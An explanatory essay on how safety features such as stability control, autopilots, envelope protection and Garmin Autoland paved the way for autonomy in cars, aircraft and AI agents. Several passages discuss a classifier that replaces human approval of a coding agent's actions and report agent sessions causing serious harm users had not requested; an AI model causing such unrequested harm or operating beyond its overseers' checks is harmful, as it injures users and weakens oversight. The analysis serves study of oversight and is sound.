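# How safety features became steps toward autonomy in vehicles, medicine and AI

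## Safety features, autonomy and how one can lead to the other

Many machines that now run with little human attention contain parts that engineers first built to protect their operators. A common example is the electronic stability program (ESP), an anti-skid system that the German supplier Bosch and the carmaker Daimler-Benz put on sale in 1995. According to Bosch, its sensors check 25 times a second whether the car is going where the driver is steering. If it is not, the system cuts engine torque and brakes individual wheels to bring the car back on course.

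A system that can brake a wheel when the driver isn't pressing the pedal can also help to stop the whole car. Bosch's *ESP®*, a company history of the system, describes its role in automatic emergency braking. Radar sensors or cameras detect a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian ahead. The car sounds a warning, then gives a short jerk of the brakes. If the driver still does nothing, ESP builds up the brake pressure and the car stops. Bosch now calls ESP the basic technology for many driver assistance systems and for automated driving.

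So a device that protected drivers may also have helped make drivers unnecessary. Did it, and did it reduce or increase harm overall? The same questions apply to aircraft autopilots, insulin pumps, the training method behind ChatGPT and the checks AI companies place around their models.

### Safety feature, autonomy and dual effect

A safety feature is a device, technique or rule introduced with the stated purpose of reducing harm. The definition depends on purpose because results often become clear only years later. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of vehicle engineers, similarly defines an "active safety system" as one designed mainly for safety and only secondarily, if at all, for comfort or convenience.

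A device's purpose can be hard to identify, though. SAE classes adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, as a convenience feature. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists it under "partially automated safety features". An archived version of NHTSA's *Automated Vehicles for Safety* also listed "highway autopilot" under fully automated safety features. If the term is that broad, it covers any automation that might prevent a crash and stops being useful. That is a reason to look at what the makers said a device was for when they first sold it.

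Autonomy is how much a system does, and for how long, without a person deciding or checking each step. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use a similar definition in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* for AI agents, which are programs that take actions such as running code or clicking through websites. They rank agents by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their main claim is that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. For example, a very capable agent that must ask before every action has less autonomy than a program that can only do sums but does them all day without anyone checking.

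Usage data fit this separation fairly well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The typical stretch was about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. Users also seem to have let the agent work more independently.

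SAE avoids the word "autonomous" for cars, partly because in law it means self-governing, whereas even the most advanced driving systems follow their users' commands. Autonomy can also mean working unsupervised, which does not imply self-government.

A safety feature has a dual effect when it lowers the risk of a given use and also makes more use, or riskier use, possible. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) give an extreme case in *AI Safety*. A rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk will improve her grip, so she will climb higher and fall further, and anyone who cares about her should refuse. They argue that AI safety measures may work the same way, preventing early failures and so postponing the first serious one until AI systems are more powerful and the damage is greater.

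The conclusion follows if one grants that a failure will come, that later failures are worse and that the safety measure delays the first failure. The argument depends most on the certainty of failure, which is the premise people would dispute in most of engineering. It also ranks outcomes only by the size of the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues describe a case where that ranking is wrong, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack bigger, but is still plainly right. They also concede that some measures differ from chalk. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber up and also give her something to grab on the way down. Whether a dual effect is good or bad on balance therefore depends on the particular feature, and judging it requires counting all of the harm.

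### Who watches the road: the SAE levels

SAE's standard scale of automation for cars has six levels. The main division is between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, the driver monitors the road, even if the car is steering and braking. From level 3 upward, the system does the monitoring.

| Level and SAE name | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who steps in when the system cannot continue |
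|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, continuously | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed, continuously | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional driving automation | Does all the driving, in limited conditions | System | A person, who must be ready to take over |
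| 4, high driving automation | Does all the driving, in limited conditions | System | System, which brings the car to a safe stop |
| 5, full driving automation | Does all the driving, wherever an ordinary driver could | System | System |

NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* summarizes levels 0 to 2 for drivers as "you drive, you monitor" and levels 4 and 5 as "system drives, you ride." Level 3 fits neither description, because the person may stop watching but must be able to take over when the car signals.

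SAE International does not count stability control or emergency braking toward any level of driving automation, because they act only for a moment and don't change the driver's job. A car with every such device and nothing else is still at level 0. A safety feature can therefore supply parts for automation without itself automating any driving in SAE's sense.

The levels also describe design rather than behaviour, so "who watches the road" means who is supposed to watch it. In SAE's example, a person who has fallen asleep behind the wheel of a level 3 car is still officially responsible for taking over. The manufacturer assigns the level, and no test can determine it.

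### Reuse, substitution and permission

A safety feature can lead to more autonomy by at least three routes.

- Reuse: engineers take parts built for safety, such as sensors, actuators or training methods, and use them again in a more autonomous system. ESP's computer-controlled brakes now serve automated driving.
- Substitution: the safety feature takes over a checking job that a person did, so the person can leave. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier, meaning a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, reviews actions that users otherwise approve one at a time.
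- Permission: the safety feature persuades a regulator, a company or a user to allow something they would have refused. As Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains, the company made automatic approval the standard setting on several plans after tests in which the classifier matched or beat human review.

Claude Code appears twice because the routes can occur together. The classifier did the approver's job, and evidence that it did the job well was the argument for letting the agent run. Permission does not have to come from an official body. Cappelen and colleagues, for example, suggest that if AI seems safe it will attract more funding, which could bring dangerous systems sooner.

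Safety features can lead to autonomy without anyone acting in bad faith. According to Bosch's *Staying on track*, the company set up the team behind ESP in July 1984 to keep cars stable and steerable when they were about to skid in a bend. Bosch, which has an obvious interest in the figure, estimates that ESP saved about 15,000 lives in the EU in 25 years. For the United States, the company cites an NHTSA estimate of more than 7,000 lives between 2011 and 2015. Engineers later used the same hardware for automation. Bosch is open about this link and presents automation as a further way to prevent crashes, since a machine can take over monotonous and tiring work.

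### Risk, use and total harm

Most disputes about dual effects come down to one multiplication:

expected harm = risk per unit of use × exposure

Exposure is the amount of use over which harm can occur, measured in units such as miles, flights, patient-days or agent actions. A safety feature is usually meant to lower the risk per unit, while more autonomy usually raises exposure.

A hypothetical fleet of cars drives 1 million miles a year and injures 10 people. A new feature halves the injury rate to 5 per million miles. Because the cars are now safer and less tiring to use, people drive them 3 million miles a year. The fleet then injures 15 people a year, 50% more than before, even though each mile is safer.

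If a feature multiplies risk by *a* and use by *b*, it multiplies total harm by *a* × *b*. Halving the risk therefore reduces harm as long as use less than doubles, and cutting the risk by 90% reduces harm as long as use grows less than tenfold. If the extra use is more dangerous, such as driving at night or on ice, the average risk per mile falls by less than the first tests suggested. Researchers call it risk compensation when people respond to a safer system by using it more, or in more dangerous ways.

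Anthropic graded Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Team and enterprise users who adopted auto mode also shipped about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Multiplying the two ratios (0.38 × 1.25) puts total harm at a bit under half its former level. That is encouraging but only a rough guess, because the percentages cover only flagged sessions and don't show how often each kind of session gets flagged. Pull requests are also a poor measure of exposure, because an agent that runs unattended for hours may take many more actions per pull request.

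Benefits also grow with use, so a feature that increases total harm is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose every mile in the invented fleet is worth $1 to the traveller and every injury costs $50,000. Before the feature, the trips were worth $1 million and the injuries cost $500,000, a net gain of $500,000. Afterward, the trips are worth $3 million and the injuries cost $750,000, a net gain of $2.25 million. Most people would accept that trade, at least if the people injured are the ones travelling, but it looks worse if they are mostly pedestrians.

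Cappelen and colleagues accept this reasoning for aviation. They write that maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft, and so to deadlier crashes, but that mass air travel is worth it. They do not apply the same reasoning to advanced AI, where they think the possible damage may have no upper limit. Much of the disagreement over AI safeguards depends on whether a society could recover from the worst failure and learn from it, as it does after a plane crash.

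### Why sequence is not cause

ESP came before cars that drive themselves on public roads, but the order alone does not show that one caused the other. Official accounts have sometimes presented autonomy as the last in a series of steps. The archived NHTSA page described self-driving cars as arriving "by progressing through six levels" of driver assistance, and SAE International wrote of a "step-wise progression" when it introduced its levels in 2014. By 2021, however, SAE was stating that the numbers imply no order of deployment. The history of deployment supports the later statement, because level 4 shuttles have carried airport passengers along enclosed tracks for decades, starting well before level 2 cars went on sale.

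Research on self-driving cars also developed independently of safety features such as ESP. Bengler, Dietmayer and colleagues (2014), in *Three Decades of Driver Assistance Systems*, trace it to projects in the late 1980s such as PATH in California and PROMETHEUS in Europe. In 1995, the year ESP reached the market, a research car drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark, in automated mode for about 95% of the trip.

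ESP probably changed the cost and timing of vehicle automation. It brought an electronic gyroscope into ordinary cars, which Bengler and colleagues note opened up a range of further uses. Mass production made the parts smaller and cheaper. Without ESP, the builders of automated cars would still have needed brakes that a computer could operate, but would likely have developed them later and at greater expense. Nesbitt (2025), in *Electronic stability control builds the foundation for SAFER ROADS*, calls ESP the foundation of a more automated future. That is a fair description of how the technology was reused, but it doesn't establish how much later that future would have come without ESP.

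A fair account judges the benefits of a safety feature, too, against what would have happened without it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) likewise argues that safety research should improve safety more than would have happened by default.

Whether a feature appears to add or remove oversight can depend on what it is compared with. Claude Code's auto mode looks like a loss of oversight compared with a programmer who reads every command carefully, but many programmers were not doing that. Anthropic found in February 2026, months before it changed the default, that experienced users already let the agent run without manual approval in over 40% of sessions. Compared with those sessions, auto mode's classifier adds a check.

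### Four questions for each case

The cases differ a good deal in their technology and in the quality of their evidence. The same four questions make them comparable.

1. What was the stated purpose? This means what the makers or regulators said at the time, and whether safety was the main aim or one selling point among several.
2. Which route operated: reuse, substitution, permission or a mixture? A part that engineers reuse leaves a technical trail. Permission is harder to trace, because it depends on why someone said yes.
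3. What did anyone measure? Studies often report risk per mile or per session and say nothing about how much use grew. It also matters who did the measuring, since the maker of a product is often the only party with the data.
4. What is the counterfactual? The later system might never have appeared without the safety feature, or it might have come a few years later, or at about the same time with different parts.

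## Aircraft: from the 1914 stabilizer to smaller crews

Automatic flight became famous at a safety competition. On 18 June 1914, on the Seine near Paris, Lawrence Sperry, a 21-year-old American, flew a biplane past the judges of the Concours de la Sécurité en Aéroplane with both hands in the air. According to the history site HistoryNet, his mechanic then climbed about seven feet out along one wing. The plane tipped under the shifted weight and levelled itself. On the last pass both men were out on the wings, leaving the pilot's seat empty. Sperry won 50,000 francs, about $10,000 at the time.

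### How the stabilizer worked

Sperry wanted a device that would hold an aircraft's course and attitude (its angle in the air) in all circumstances. He built it around gyroscopes, which are fast-spinning wheels mounted so that they can swivel freely. The spin makes each wheel resist any change in the direction of its axis, so it does not tilt when the aircraft does. The angle between the wheel and the airframe therefore shows how far the aircraft has tilted.

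The correction then takes four steps:

1. A gust pushes the right wing down.
2. The gyroscope stays where it was. The airframe moves around it, and this relative movement opens an air valve.
3. Compressed air drives a piston, and levers connect the piston to the control surfaces, the hinged panels that turn the aircraft.
4. The aircraft rolls back. As the angle shrinks, the valve closes and the panels return to neutral.

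Engineers call this negative feedback. In its simplest form, the movement of the control surface is

correction = *k* × (desired angle − actual angle)

where *k* sets how strongly the device reacts. If *k* is 2, a tilt of 5 degrees moves the panel by 10 degrees, and a tilt of 1 degree moves it by 2. A small *k* leaves the aircraft wallowing, while a very large one makes it overshoot and rock from side to side.

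The device weighed 40 pounds. It also had a wind gauge that sensed when the aircraft was flying too slowly and about to stall, or lose lift from its wings, and then made a correction.

Tests before the competition had already shown how hard it is to supervise such a machine. The US Navy sent Lieutenant Patrick Bellinger to fly with Sperry. Bellinger tended to grab the controls whenever the stabilizer seemed slow. On one flight he held back for too long and the plane flew into the water, though neither man was hurt.

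The stabilizer was first reused during the First World War, when Sperry and the engineer Charles Kettering built a pilotless flying bomb with gyroscopic control. The bomb never worked well, mainly because of its engines.

Civil aircraft fitted with the device still carried a pilot. TIME described a later Sperry model that had guided a three-engined Ford plane for nearly 60 trial hours, returning it to level and to its course after gusts. The model was justified as a remedy for fatigue, because it relieved the pilot of constant attention to the controls and reacted faster than a sleepy pilot would. AASHTO's *One Hundred Years Ago Today in Transportation* (2014) gives the same reason for its successors and adds that pilots could then attend to navigation and mechanical trouble.

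### Landing in fog and refusing dangerous commands

Landing is much harder than holding a course because an error of a few feet matters. Airliners can now land themselves in very low visibility, using radio signals from the airport and a radar altimeter that measures their height above the ground. According to The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, the standards for these "Category III" systems require two or three copies of the autopilots, altimeters and navigation equipment. The target for airliners is no more than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours.

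Automatic landing has a clear dual effect in fog. It makes landing safer, since a pilot who can't see the runway can't land on it reliably, and it makes landing possible when the safest response is usually to land somewhere else. Much of the benefit to airlines is punctuality.

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, is a "fly-by-wire" aircraft, in which the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers that move the control surfaces. As a safety feature, the computers also enforce a flight envelope, the range of speeds and angles at which the aircraft flies safely. If a pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the computers normally raise the nose only as far as they can without causing a stall.

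Envelope protection exists to prevent loss of control in flight. Airbus' *Accident Rates* puts the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents 90% lower for aircraft with this protection, which Airbus calls generation 4, than for the previous generation. These aircraft still need a pilot, but envelope protection shifts final authority over some decisions from the pilot to the software.

### From three people in the cockpit to two

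Many early jets carried two pilots and a flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems. If automation substitutes for people, it should have made these crews smaller. Manufacturers wanted to eliminate the flight engineer's position, but the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, fought them. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981), President Reagan set up a task force on the question under a deal that averted a pilots' walkout.

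*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) reviewed the government's approval of the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80 jet for a crew of two, as well as plans for the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310. The task force's three members were a former Air Force secretary, a NASA test pilot and an Air Force general. They had 120 days, in which they held ten days of hearings, rode in cockpits, and built their own database of 230 accidents involving US passenger jets.

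| US passenger jets, 1971–1980 | Crew of two | Crew of three |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the first row shows a statistically significant difference, and injuries from turbulence on Boeing 747s account for most of it. In the crew-related rows, two-person crews look slightly safer per departure but slightly less safe per hour, because the bigger jets with three-person crews flew longer trips. The task force preferred to measure exposure by departures, since most accidents happen near airports.

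Some of the other evidence favoured the larger crew. Two-person crews appeared to report more departures from their assigned altitude. In 37% of the near-collisions that three-person crews reported seeing in time to avoid, the third person had spotted the other aircraft first. However, these reports were voluntary, and the task force gave them little weight.

McLucas and his colleagues called the two safety records "statistically indistinguishable" and concluded that crews of two were "at least as safe". The second claim is stronger than the first. Only 74 of the 230 accidents involved a crew factor, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction. None of the official investigations had considered crew size as a cause.

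Boeing argued that automatic systems on the 757 and 767 would run and monitor the aircraft's equipment more reliably than a third crew member could. ALPA replied that the new equipment would replace physical work with mental work, which the usual tests did not measure. The maker of the DC-9-80 conceded that its own analysis left out mental workload.

But two-person jets were already common before digital cockpits arrived. The first entered US service in the mid-1960s, and by 1980 two-person jets made 42% of scheduled airline passenger departures. Digital cockpits probably helped the two-person crew spread to larger aircraft and longer routes, where airlines might otherwise have kept a third crew member for some years more.

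### From two pilots to one?

The debate is now about whether flights need a second pilot. The European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA, commissioned a study of two proposals. In "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other rested. In single-pilot operations, a single pilot would fly from takeoff to landing. The researchers used workshops, surveys and flight simulators. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports the simulator tests of a lone pilot's workload, awareness and decision-making during the cruise, both in normal flight and when equipment failed.

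EASA concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that even the first proposal was as safe as two pilots. The lone pilot might fall ill, doze off or need the toilet, and nobody would be there to catch mistakes. A resting pilot called back suddenly would still be groggy. A NASA study of different crew sizes also found that human pilots were critical to recovering from abnormal situations (Werfelman, 2018).

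The American and European verdicts rested on similarly inconclusive evidence, though they look opposed. The 1981 task force in effect asked whether anyone had shown that a third person made flying safer, while EASA asked whether anyone had shown that flying would be equally safe without the second pilot. When the data can't settle the matter, the result depends heavily on which side has to prove its case. EASA's question seems better for a change that would be hard to reverse.

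The regulator has not ruled out smaller crews. It plans to focus on a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors whether pilots are alert, and to introduce it first on flights with two pilots. If the technology proves useful there, it may become the basis for "new operational concepts". A safety feature would then have led to autonomy by substitution and permission, as the regulator had said in advance it might. The European pilots' group ECA expects this, and describes single-pilot flight as the industry's next intended step.

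### An emergency system that conscious pilots used

Many small aircraft already fly with a single pilot, and if that pilot passes out, nobody on board can land. The electronics company Garmin makes Emergency Autoland for that situation. The Air Current traces the system to a 1999 crash in which a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure and flew on for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew.

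Anyone on board can start the system with a button, and it can also start itself. It holds the aircraft level, or climbs if high ground is nearby. It then chooses an airport by weighing runway size, wind and rain, broadcasts a warning, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. Garmin built it largely from its existing technology, including navigation equipment, digital autopilots and synthetic speech.

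US regulators first certified Garmin Autoland in 2020. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had it. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports one recorded use in a real emergency.

Garmin Autoland was first activated in service on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engined King Air lost cabin pressure while climbing out of Aspen, Colorado. The system took over and landed the aircraft near Denver. Its designers had imagined it being used when a pilot was incapacitated, but AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reported that neither of the two pilots was. They had put on oxygen masks and, according to their company, chose to leave the automation on because the situation was complex and unpredictable.

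The distinction matters because Garmin won approval by arguing that a flight whose pilot has collapsed will probably end badly anyway, so an emergency system need not be as reliable as the automatic landing system on an airliner. Regulators broadly agreed. To use invented numbers, if 95 of 100 such flights would otherwise crash and the system fails on 1 landing in 100, it prevents 94 crashes. If the same system landed 100 ordinary flights, which two healthy pilots would almost certainly have landed safely, it would cause about one crash.

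The King Air case was somewhere in between, because the pilots were capable but the emergency was real. The automatic landing was also awkward to supervise. The crew could talk only on the emergency radio frequency unless they cancelled the landing, and the software cannot break off a bad approach and try again. Garmin is reviewing its assumptions. One safe landing is very little evidence of how often the system would fail.

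Reliable Robotics, another American company, is developing an autopilot for every phase of normal flight, first with a pilot on board and later without one. Because the system is for everyday use, it has to meet the full standards, which takes longer.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) gave what is still the standard explanation of why it is so hard for a trained person to watch a machine and step in. Her main examples were chemical plants and power stations, with some from cockpits.

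Designers often automate because they consider people unreliable. They automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who gets an arbitrary collection of the hardest tasks. The operator must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge thought people would struggle to do either.

Even highly motivated people, she noted, cannot keep a close visual watch for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Drivers of partly automated cars also struggle to stay attentive.

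Taking over from an automatic system fails for other reasons. Manual skills decay without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again at the controls. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the system is doing, which takes time to build. At some plants, workers on manual control came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to act within seconds can't do that. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

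Her final irony is that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or giving them simulator time. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend her argument to training, procedures and design, which can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

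Air France flight 447 is the usual example. On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris passed through high cloud at night, and ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot switched off and the computers dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall. The captain was resting, and the two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which airline pilots almost never do. One of them pulled the nose up and mostly kept it up. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

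The crash fits almost every part of Bainbridge's account. The crew had to take over without warning, at the worst moment, using a skill they had hardly used. The safety feature that might have saved them was lost with the autopilot because both depended on the same measurements. The accident shows that some of the risk moved from ordinary flying to the rare moments when the crew must take over from the autopilot. One crash can't show that automation does more harm than good, because crews who flew every ocean crossing by hand would be tired, and fatigue also causes crashes.

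Automation also brought new mistakes. In 1992 an early A320 crashed in France, killing 87 people, probably because the pilots had the autopilot in the wrong mode when they entered a command.

### Control moved, and blame stayed

Pilots still answer for flights they control less and less. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, traced the technical, social and legal history of autopilots and of cruise control in cars. They found that attention stayed on human responsibility even as machines took over more of what the humans did. They therefore doubted that driverless cars would cause a legal crisis, since people could still be blamed under the existing rules. They wanted the law to focus more on designers and engineers, who know far more about a system than its users do.

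Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes* discusses two names for people in this position, "liability sponges" and "moral crumple zones". A crumple zone is the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision.

The Air Current judged that if the landing had gone wrong, the King Air's pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame for relying on the system, whether or not they had the information to supervise it. The flight manual only outlined how the system worked. Reliable Robotics intends to keep a pilot accountable even after the pilot has moved to the ground, partly because regulation already holds pilots accountable.

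One defence of this arrangement is that somebody has to make the final decision in an emergency, and a pilot who will answer for it has good reason to stay involved. But the habit of blaming pilots can distort the evidence. If investigators record a confusing handover as pilot error, pilots will look worse than they are, which strengthens the case for removing them.

### How much of the safety gain comes from automation?

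Flying has become far safer as it has grown. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) counts 1.8 million airline jet flights in 1965 and 35.2 million in 2025, about twenty times as many, but the number of accidents has fallen from decade to decade.

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the rate of fatal accidents fell by 60% between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025, while departures rose by 22%. The number of fatal accidents therefore roughly halved (0.40 × 1.22 = 0.49), so the extra flying offset only a small part of the gain in safety. Most of that extra flying probably had little to do with automation, since people fly more as they get richer and fares fall.

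Safety figures fluctuate from year to year. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports that the accident rate fell to 1.32 per million flights in 2025, but deaths rose to 394, mostly because of two crashes.

The best evidence for automation is the comparison between generations of aircraft. Over ten years, Airbus finds about 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights for aircraft with envelope protection and 0.12 to 0.14 for the previous generation. Software probably does not account for all of this roughly 70% reduction, because the aircraft with envelope protection are also newer, and different airlines fly them in different places. Airbus also has an interest in the result because it sells these aircraft. Its figures leave out the Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025, killing 260 people, because investigators had not yet settled the cause.

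Boeing's figures by aircraft type are another reason for caution. The original A320 family has envelope protection and the 737-600 to -900 models have conventional controls, but both have lost fewer than 0.1 aircraft per million departures in fatal accidents. Boeing is an interested party too, but the comparison shows no obvious large effect of envelope protection.

A reasonable guess is that automation accounts for less than half of the recent improvement in accident rates. If the share of flights with envelope protection had doubled from 30% to 60% between the two decades, and each generation of aircraft had kept its present accident rate, the average rate would have fallen by about a quarter. That is less than half of the 60% drop that Boeing recorded. The calculation is rough because the shares are invented, and attributing the whole gap between generations to automation is generous.

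The share is probably smaller for the whole jet age. Boeing notes that fatal accident rates fell sharply in the first decade of jet travel, long before the A320. Better air traffic control, crew training and collision warnings came later and also helped. Nobody can estimate the basic autopilot's contribution this way, because no comparable fleet of airliners flies without one.

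## Cars: from anti-lock brakes to Tesla's Autopilot and robotaxi

Cars give better evidence than airliners of what a single device does, because carmakers often sold the same model with and without it. The reuse of parts is also unusually easy to trace, from anti-lock brakes in 1978 to the car with no brake pedal in which Tesla began selling rides in Austin, Texas, in September 2026.

### Brakes that a computer can apply

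When a driver brakes hard on a wet road, the wheels can lock. The tyres then slide, and a car on sliding front tyres doesn't steer. Engineers measure the sliding as slip:

slip = (speed of the car − speed of the tyre's surface) ÷ speed of the car

If the car moves at 20 metres per second and the tyre's surface turns at 16, the slip is 20%. A locked wheel has a slip of 100%. Tyres usually grip best at roughly 10 to 20% slip.

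An anti-lock braking system (ABS) keeps the wheels near that range. A sensor measures each wheel's speed. When a wheel slows too abruptly, a valve releases some brake pressure, the wheel picks up speed and the pressure returns. The cycle repeats several times a second.

Basic ABS only regulates brake pressure the driver creates. Traction control, which Bengler and colleagues describe as a later addition to ABS, can brake a spinning wheel while the driver presses the accelerator. This requires a pump that builds pressure without the brake pedal, and that pump made it possible for a computer to brake the car by itself.

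Electronic stability control (ESC), the general name for systems like Bosch's ESP, uses the same valves, pump and wheel sensors. From the steering angle and the speed, the computer works out how fast the car should be turning. A gyroscope measures how fast it is actually turning. In a steady bend,

rate of turn = speed ÷ radius of the bend

A car travelling at 20 metres per second around a bend with a radius of 100 metres should turn at 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, per second. If the gyroscope measures 17 degrees per second, the rear is sliding outward, and electronic stability control brakes the outer front wheel to straighten the car. If it measures 6, the car is turning too little, and braking the inner rear wheel helps it turn more.

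### Sensors that face the road

ABS and ESC measure only the car's own movement. Adaptive cruise control, which Bengler and colleagues date to 1999, added radar to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead. At first it worked only above 30 km/h. It was a comfort feature, but the collision systems of 2003 to 2006 reused its radar to warn drivers and then brake. So not every part that later went into automated driving came from safety engineering.

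Cameras came into cars with lane departure warnings, and lane-keeping systems then used the cameras to steer. Electrically controlled steering let cars steer themselves into parking spaces. By 2013 some carmakers had combined steering and speed control in traffic-jam assistants that worked hands-off at up to 30 km/h.

| Feature | On sale from | What it reused | What it added | Required in new vehicles |
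|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes | 1978 | Hydraulic brakes | Wheel-speed sensors, computer-controlled valves | In practice, as part of stability control |
| Stability control | 1995 | Anti-lock and traction control parts | Gyroscope, steering-angle sensor | US from September 2011, EU from November 2014 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 1999 | Computer-controlled brakes and engine | Radar | No |
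| Automatic emergency braking | 2003–2006 | Cruise-control radar, computer-controlled brakes | Braking when the driver fails to react | EU trucks from November 2013, cars later; US cars from September 2029 |
| Lane-keeping | Early 2000s | Lane-warning camera, electric steering | Automatic steering corrections | EU trucks from November 2013, warning only |

Carmakers could have automated more than they did. IEEE Spectrum's *How Self-Driving Cars Will Sneak Onto Our Roads* describes a ride in a Ford whose driver took his hands off the wheel. The car steered itself back into its lane once, and after that it only warned him. It was technically capable of correcting repeatedly, but Ford and other companies limited the feature so that drivers would keep paying attention.

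The US requirement for automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA (2024) set for September 2029, may be delayed. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline to 2031 because the technology had progressed less than expected. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that the government was meanwhile "fast-tracking" autonomous vehicles, which use automatic braking themselves.

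### How many lives did these features save?

Anti-lock brakes did less than their makers hoped. NHTSA's *Technical Report on the Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars* (2009) used crash data from 1995 to 2007 and found that the brakes had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. Fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 9%, with a 90% confidence interval of 3% to 15%. Non-fatal crashes fell by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks, according to Consumer Reports' *Government study confirms ABS effectiveness, but mysteries linger* (2009).

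One possible explanation is that drivers who panic can now steer while braking hard, and some steer off the road. Another is that drivers took more risks, which a later experiment with taxis tested. Whatever the cause, ABS may have saved the most lives by supplying parts for stability control.

The evidence for stability control is much stronger. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) uses the formula

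lives saved = *F* × *E* ÷ (1 − *E*)

where *F* is the number of people who died in the relevant crashes despite having the system, and *E* is the share of such deaths that it prevents. In 2015, 1,411 people died in single-vehicle crashes of passenger cars with ESC as standard equipment. The agency puts *E* at 0.378 for these cars, so the 1,411 deaths are the 62.2% that the system did not prevent. Without it, about 2,268 people would have died, or 857 more. Adding SUVs, vans and pickups brings the estimate for 2015 to 1,949 lives, part of the five-year total of more than 7,000 that Bosch cites.

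The result depends heavily on *E*. NHTSA's earlier value for cars was 0.55, which would have raised the estimate from 857 lives saved to about 1,725. The estimate is conservative because it leaves out cars on which ESC was optional and crashes between vehicles.

To find *E*, researchers looked at car models that had gone from having no ESC to having it as standard. They compared the crashes ESC should prevent, such as skidding off the road, with control crashes that it could hardly affect, such as being hit from behind. If there were 100 preventable crashes per 100 control crashes before ESC and 62 per 100 after, *E* is 38%. This method largely cancels out differences in mileage, so if ESC led people to drive more, both kinds of crash would rise together and *E* would not change. The formula therefore measures the reduction in risk, not the change in total harm. For passenger cars, driving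 would have had to grow by about 60% to cancel the benefit, and it is hard to believe that ESC caused such a large increase.

Estimates for emergency braking vary more widely. NHTSA projected that its 2024 rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. Automotive Fleet's *Widespread Vehicle Safety Tech Adoption Could Save 20,000 Lives Annually* gives a Consumer Reports estimate of 11,000 deaths prevented, but that figure covers emergency braking, lane departure warning and blind-spot warning together, on every vehicle in the country. NHTSA's figure covers only what the rule adds, when most new cars already have some form of emergency braking.

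Studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found that cars with collision warning and automatic emergency braking ran into the back of other vehicles about half as often as cars without them. Rear-end crashes injure many people but kill comparatively few, so halving them saves relatively few lives.

### Does partial automation prevent any more crashes?

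Partial automation (SAE level 2) combines adaptive cruise control with continuous steering, and it could make driving safer. According to CleanTechnica (2024), drivers using adaptive cruise control leave longer gaps behind the car ahead and change lanes less, and lane centring could prevent a car from drifting.

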